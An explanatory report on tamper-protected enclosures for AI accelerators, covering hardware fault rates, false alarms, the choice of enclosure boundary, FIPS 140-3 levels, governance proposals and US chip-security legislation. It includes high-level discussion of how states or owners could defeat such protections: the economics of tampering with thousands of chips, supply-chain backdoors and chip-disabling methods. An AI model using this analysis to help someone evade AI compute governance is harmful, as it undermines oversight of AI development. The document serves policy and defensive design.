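Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, and attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. That is about 327 faults in 2,370 accelerator-years, or 0.14 per accelerator each year. At that rate, a sealed server with eight accelerators would have about one hardware fault a year, and a sealed rack with 72 would have about ten.

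Many of these faults could be fixed without opening the enclosure. A technician can replace a network switch or cable outside the enclosure, and restarting a GPU clears some errors. A dead GPU, failed high-bandwidth memory or a coolant leak inside the enclosure would require opening it, unless the operator could stop using the affected part. GPU problems, including memory faults, caused just under 60% of the unexpected interruptions, or about 0.10 interruptions per accelerator each year.

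Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody can reopen, with spare accelerators inside to take over from failed ones. If every GPU fault were permanent, a rack of 72 would lose about 22 accelerators over three years, far too many to cover with spares. If only one in five were permanent, the rack would lose four or five. Failed accelerators are also easier to work around in the NVL72, because its GPUs connect through central switches, whereas Google's TPUs pass data along a grid of neighbours.

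The alternative is supervised repair, in which an inspector watches the technician open the enclosure, checks the work, and then installs new keys or records a new reference for the sensors. The owner must not be able to do this alone, because an AI enclosure has to protect against its owner. Entrust's guide for the nShield Connect explains how to disable and re-enable its tamper detection, which is reasonable when the customer wants to keep thieves out.

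### False alarms

Sensors that check the wall many times a second need a very low error rate to avoid frequent false alarms. Garb and colleagues report that measuring a whole PUF enclosure takes 50 milliseconds, which allows about 630 million checks a year. To average no more than one false alarm a year, a site with 100,000 such enclosures would need an error rate below about 2 in 100 trillion checks. Requiring several abnormal readings in a row would reduce false alarms from random noise, but not from gradual changes caused by heat or ageing, and it would slow the response.

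A PUF that fails to reproduce its key at start-up is less of a problem, because the circuit can try again. Maringer and Hiller give typical targets of one failure per million or per billion attempts. If 100,000 enclosures each restarted once a week, the one-in-a-million target would allow about five failures a year, and the one-in-a-billion target would allow one in roughly 190 years.

There is little evidence on how often real enclosures would raise false alarms. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set their alarm threshold at the largest deviation they saw without tampering, so their test had no false alarms by design. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, who reviewed attacks on circuit boards in *SoK* (2024), knew of no comprehensive study of how environmental and manufacturing variation affects tamper detection. Until someone runs a large trial in a working data centre, letting a single sensor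 permanently destroy an expensive accelerator would be risky.

### Choosing the boundary

The wall could surround a chip, a circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) allows either one accelerator per enclosure or several that share a checking processor. The table uses the fault rates from the Llama 3 run.

| Boundary | Security | Faults inside per year | Speed of deployment |
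|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Smallest surface; attacker needs chip-editing tools | Up to 0.1 | Slowest; the chip maker must change its design |
| Board with one accelerator | Also covers the wiring between components | About 0.1 | Needs a design for each type of board |
| Tray with 8 accelerators | One breach exposes 8 | About 1 | Faster; can follow standard tray dimensions |
| Rack with 72 accelerators | One breach exposes 72; large surface with many openings | About 10 | Fastest of the four |

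The argument for protecting the chip is that it costs more to attack than the circuit board. Harrison and colleagues note that the features an attacker must alter on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those on a chip. A board can often be attacked with soldering irons and cheap electronic tools, while a chip may require a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and rewires microscopic circuits. If the chip encrypts everything that leaves it, an attacker gains much less by tampering with the board. Harrison and colleagues add that a state could realistically attack the chip as well, so critical systems need protection at both levels.

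Chip-level protection would arrive slowly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new security hardware to all leading designs. Older accelerators would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. By contrast, they think a basic tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres could be ready in one to three years.

For accelerators already in use, a tray-sized enclosure looks like the best compromise because it can follow standard dimensions and a fault inside affects only a few accelerators. New accelerators could combine it with protection on the chip, so that an attacker who got through the outer wall would still need to bring delicate tools to the chip's surface.

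Some proposals draw the boundary around the whole building. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining signed hardware reports with tamper-evident cameras and access logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could later check samples against the declared work. Repairs would be much simpler, because technicians could open any server. But the fingerprinting scheme fails if the owner has a hidden cable or radio link out of the building, and the paper leaves to others the physical monitoring needed to rule that out.

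### Prototypes for AI hardware

The company TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a recruitment notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that the product prevents alterations to AI chips down to the nanometre scale, and that a new engineer would design parts including sensor layers and conductive traces. The notice includes no test results. TamperSec was still hiring people to design its sensors, so the product was probably some way from finished.

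Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype of flexHEG's checking processor, which monitors an accelerator through its power consumption, but the prototype doesn't include the enclosure. The closest published enclosure test is probably the original trial of anti-tamper radio. According to Shaygan Tabar and colleagues, that system monitored an entire 19-inch rack server under real-world conditions and could detect probing needles less than a millimetre thick. Their own later trial used a desktop computer with working fans and a power supply. Researchers have also measured 115 capacitive covers, though the temperature data that Garb and colleagues analysed stop at 60°C. Neither the desktop case nor the covers enclosed an accelerator giving off a kilowatt of heat.

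## How AI governance proposals use the levels, and what the levels leave out

Proposals for governing AI through hardware usually call for protection against tampering without specifying how strong it must be. A few refer to FIPS 140, either as a source of ideas for the enclosure or as a model for a new standard.

### What the proposals ask for

Two reports from January 2024 set out much of the early case for hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs). One was a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. According to the abstract in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper covers how HEMs could support export controls, how they might be attacked and possible defences. No security standard appears in the abstract. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one of the paper's ideas, a licence that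 the owner must keep renewing. If the licence expires, the accelerator drops to 1% of its normal performance.

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware and any applicable licence were up to date. CNAS wants manufacturers to make chips tamper-evident first and work towards "tamper-proofing" later. Its summary of the plan does not mention FIPS 140.

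*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that set out the flexHEG design, lists a "FIPS 140-style active mesh" as one way to detect intrusion and links to a description of Level 4. But its overall requirement is stricter than Level 4, since nobody should be able to bypass the checks, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without making the accelerator permanently inoperable.

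In their flexHEG report, Petrie and Aarne cite existing Level 4 devices as evidence that strong enclosures are possible, but they do not propose requiring Level 4. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* comes closest to such a requirement. It suggests that AI hardware should comply with standards similar to Levels 3 and 4, extended to cover side channels (information leaks through signals such as power consumption) and the demands of high-performance chips.

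### Rules and security standards in 2026

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft on protecting AI models from the most capable states, requires at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for the encryptors that protect traffic between data centres. FIPS 140-3 fits these devices well because they are conventional cryptographic modules. For accelerators, the draft's list of main measures includes tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, without specifying a level.

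The Chip Security Act, a US bill against the smuggling of AI chips to China, is less demanding. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. In June, Huizenga (2026), a Republican congressman from Michigan, offered a version of the bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, an amendment to the annual defence bill. Exported AI chips would need a mechanism for verifying whether someone had illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be a location check, a periodic audit or a statement from a trusted company that it still has the chips.

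None of the amendment's requirements refers to a FIPS level. The text also states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess methods of preventing tampering and could then require them for exports.

In mid-November the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress was expected to release the defence bill's final text in December.

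### The owner as the attacker

A bank wants its HSM to resist thieves and dishonest staff, so it has good reason to guard the room and investigate alarms. But the owner of an AI accelerator may be the person the enclosure has to stop. The physical tests in FIPS 140-3 are still relevant, because a mesh detects drilling by the owner as well as by an outsider.

The main differences are that an owner with thousands of accelerators can spend years on an attack and can ruin hundreds of devices while learning how to get in. In a critique of the RAND and CNAS proposals, Rohlf (2024) argues that a state that can acquire large quantities of the hardware can usually carry out physical attacks on it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes that a state could mount an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

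Security researchers also distinguish attackers by whether they mind being caught. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to stay undetected, while an overt adversary breaks the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne describe four situations in which an enclosure might have to work:

| Purpose | Attacker | Resources and constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company acting covertly | A few trusted employees and a small number of chips; whistleblowers are a risk |
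| Checking compliance with a treaty | A state acting covertly | Perhaps hundreds of specialists; inspections and foreign intelligence are a risk |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state that may break it openly | Thousands of experts, with no need for secrecy |
| Protecting AI models from theft | Outsiders or rogue employees | One compromised device may be enough |

The threat of discovery does not always deter a company. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests they should have failed. A company could also tamper with a few accelerators and report them as lost, so inspectors would have to treat missing chips as possible violations.

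A state that helped design or manufacture an enclosure could plant a weakness in it to exploit later. Ansari considers such supply-chain attacks a more serious threat from states than breaking into chips one at a time, because one hidden flaw can affect an entire production run. FIPS validation offers little reassurance against these attacks because the standard does not cover the supply chain.

### Protecting keys and controlling future use

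Erasing an accelerator's keys leaves its computing power intact. Whether this matters depends on what the owner has promised. If the owner has promised to provide signed reports of past use, such as how much computation the chip did last month, erasing the signing key is enough to prevent forgery. If the owner has promised never to train a model above a certain size, the accelerator must stop working when someone tampers with it. A Level 4 certificate would show that breaking into the enclosure erases the keys, but not that the accelerator could no longer train models.

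Besides making the accelerator depend on a start-up key, the designers could disable the hardware itself, and Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do so:

- **Excess voltage.** Charged capacitors send a damaging surge through critical parts of the chip. Manufacturers could add this to existing designs without changing the main chip.
- **Antifuses.** Thousands or millions of tiny one-time switches change the chip's circuits so that it no longer works. The chip maker has to build them in from the start.
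- **Reactive material.** A thin layer on the chip, such as nanothermite, burns and destroys the circuits. This is the most experimental option.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also suggests deleting calibration data that the chip needs to communicate with other components. This would be less destructive than burning the chip, but an owner who obtained a copy of the data might be able to restore it.

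False alarms cost much more when they permanently disable the chip. The flexHEG memo suggests a fail-safe that destroys the chip when its protective circuits lose power. An attacker would then gain nothing by draining the battery, but a faulty battery could ruin a working accelerator on its way to the customer.

Sabotage is also a risk. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could hide a backdoor in the enclosure and use it to disable a rival's accelerators or introduce subtle errors into their computations, much as the Stuxnet malware secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges. A stronger disabling mechanism would be more attractive as a weapon.

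Remote disablement raises a similar problem even without a backdoor, because whoever controls the licences can withhold them. Ansari expects many states to reject this power unless several governments share it, and notes that nobody has yet designed this arrangement in detail. A FIPS laboratory tests whether the tamper response works when someone breaks in. A treaty partner would also want evidence that nobody could trigger the response across 100,000 accelerators at once.

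### The cost of tampering with thousands of chips

A thief may need to break into only one HSM, but an owner who wants to train a large AI model without restrictions needs thousands of usable accelerators. Rohlf argues that the cost of defeating a hardware mechanism should therefore rise at least in proportion to the number of devices. A simple formula gives the extra cost of each usable chip, on top of the price of that chip:

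**F/N + c/p + price × (1 − p)/p**

F is the fixed cost of developing the attack, N is the number of usable chips the attacker obtains, c is the cost of each attempt, and p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The last term is the cost of chips destroyed in failed attempts.

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that an attack costs $20 million to develop and the attacker wants 10,000 usable chips. Each chip costs $30,000. Each attempt costs $5,000 and succeeds half the time, and a failed attempt destroys the chip. The extra cost per usable chip is then $2,000 for development, $10,000 for two attempts and $30,000 for the destroyed chip, or $42,000 in total. For 10,000 usable chips, that adds $420 million to the $300 million price of the chips themselves.

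Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Change to the example | Extra cost per usable chip |
|---|---|
| None | $42,000 |
| 90% of attempts succeed | About $10,900 |
| Failed attempts leave the chip undamaged, so the attacker can try again | $12,000 |
| The chips have ten different designs, each needing its own $20 million attack | $60,000 |
| A software flaw bypasses the protection on every chip at almost no cost per chip | About $2,000 |
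| The attacker needs only one chip, to steal a key | About $20 million |

Nearly all the cost of stealing a single key is in developing the attack. For a large fleet, the success rate and the cost of ruined chips matter much more, which is one argument for a tamper response that destroys the accelerator. Variety in chip designs also helps, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests, because the attacker has to spread each development cost over fewer chips. The software flaw is the worst case for the defender because, with a million chips, the cost would fall to about $20 each, however good the enclosure was.

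Attackers need time as well as money. At a 50% success rate, obtaining 10,000 usable chips takes about 20,000 attempts. If each attempt occupied a specialised machine for a day, 50 machines would need 400 days, more than a third of an accelerator's useful life of about three years.

Ansari thinks that tampering with thousands of chips individually is economically implausible, even for a highly capable state. That may be true, but the $420 million in the example is well within the $1 billion budget that the SL5 draft assumes. Whether a state could afford it depends on figures that nobody has published. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device difficult to estimate.

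A FIPS rating does not include the cost of developing an attack, the cost of each attempt or the success rate. Huizenga's amendment would at least require the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of tampering with chips at scale, which is closer to what policymakers need to know.

### Tamper evidence or tamper response

The proposals differ on what an enclosure should achieve. CNAS considers that tamper evidence may be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware, and that stronger protection would reduce the need for those inspections. Ansari argues for tamper evidence as the standard for treaties too, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) inspections of nuclear sites. A state might alter its chips, but inspectors could later find the evidence.

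Petrie and Aarne say tamper-evident enclosures would probably be quicker and simpler to build because they are unlikely to need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. A false alarm would lead to an inspection rather than ruin the accelerator.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an owner had tampered with 1% of 100,000 accelerators and inspectors always recognised the signs, checking 300 at random would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered accelerator. If they recognised the signs only half the time, they would need to check about 600 for the same chance. Sampling is unlikely to detect tampering on a very small scale. If the owner had tampered with just one accelerator, inspectors checking 300 would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it, even if they always recognised the signs.

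The inspections also have to be unpredictable. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who writes as a layperson, points out that the Act's "periodic" audits don't have to be random. An owner who knew the date could move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrived.

The flexHEG memo sets a more ambitious goal, which is that no party should have the technical means to break the rules alone. It argues that penalties after the fact may be useless if a violation leads to a catastrophe. Strong enough hardware would also remove the need for chip registries and human inspections, which states might find intrusive.

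Tamper evidence cannot meet that goal, because a government that has decided to leave a treaty can expel the inspectors and open every enclosure. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, but want permanent disablement when the owner has made a binding promise about future use.

The choice depends largely on how quickly other states could react to an open violation. An enclosure that delayed the owner for a few months could be very useful if those states could respond within weeks, but even a strong enclosure would only postpone the problem if they could not respond at all. For an agreement in the next few years, tamper evidence with random inspections seems more realistic, because no one has yet published a test of a self-disabling enclosure on a working accelerator.

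FIPS 140-3 does not fit that target well. It introduces tamper evidence at Level 2, then adds harder materials and tamper response at the higher levels. No level covers an enclosure that leaves marks even a state laboratory could not conceal but does not respond to tampering. An inspectorate might need such an enclosure, and Level 4 would require it to buy a tamper response it did not want.

### Why FIPS is still a useful starting point

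The alternative to FIPS 140-3 is often no standard. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* identifies the lack of applicable standards for tamper protection on AI chips as a bottleneck for policy. FIPS already gives governments accredited laboratories, public certificates and an established way of describing enclosures. A supplier that has earned Level 4 has shown an independent laboratory that its sensors work, which is much better evidence than the supplier's own claims.

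The standard also has a long record in commercial use. The IBM 4758, the first Level 4 device, was the leading commercial cryptographic processor of the early 2000s, according to the textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*. Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken the newer Level 4 devices from IBM and Private Machines. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because few such devices exist and a state that had broken one would probably keep it secret.

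Manufacturers' secrecy is also a problem. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how these enclosures resist tampering, since hardware companies often rely on keeping their methods confidential. Although a bank can accept a laboratory's word that the design is sound, a rival state would want to examine the design itself. The flexHEG proposals call for open designs that outsiders can audit.

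Several proposals would build on the standard or cover what it leaves out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends routine audits against FIPS-inspired rules written for AI hardware, in addition to the technical extensions to Levels 3 and 4. Repeated audits could also account for attack tools that appear after certification.

CNAS wants NIST to develop technical standards and reference designs for on-chip governance. It also proposes that the US government pay outsiders to find flaws in the hardware, starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of current AI chips. Such tests could measure how long an attack takes, how often it succeeds and how much each attempt costs. Export officials could then allow better-protected chips to go to riskier destinations.

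Governments could create demand for protected chips through their own purchasing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests adding tamper protection to the rules for high-security government purchases and to FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use. The technology for the most demanding uses still has to be developed. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, ranks the development of a tamper-proof module eighth in importance. The module would store an AI model and run it entirely inside a protected boundary.
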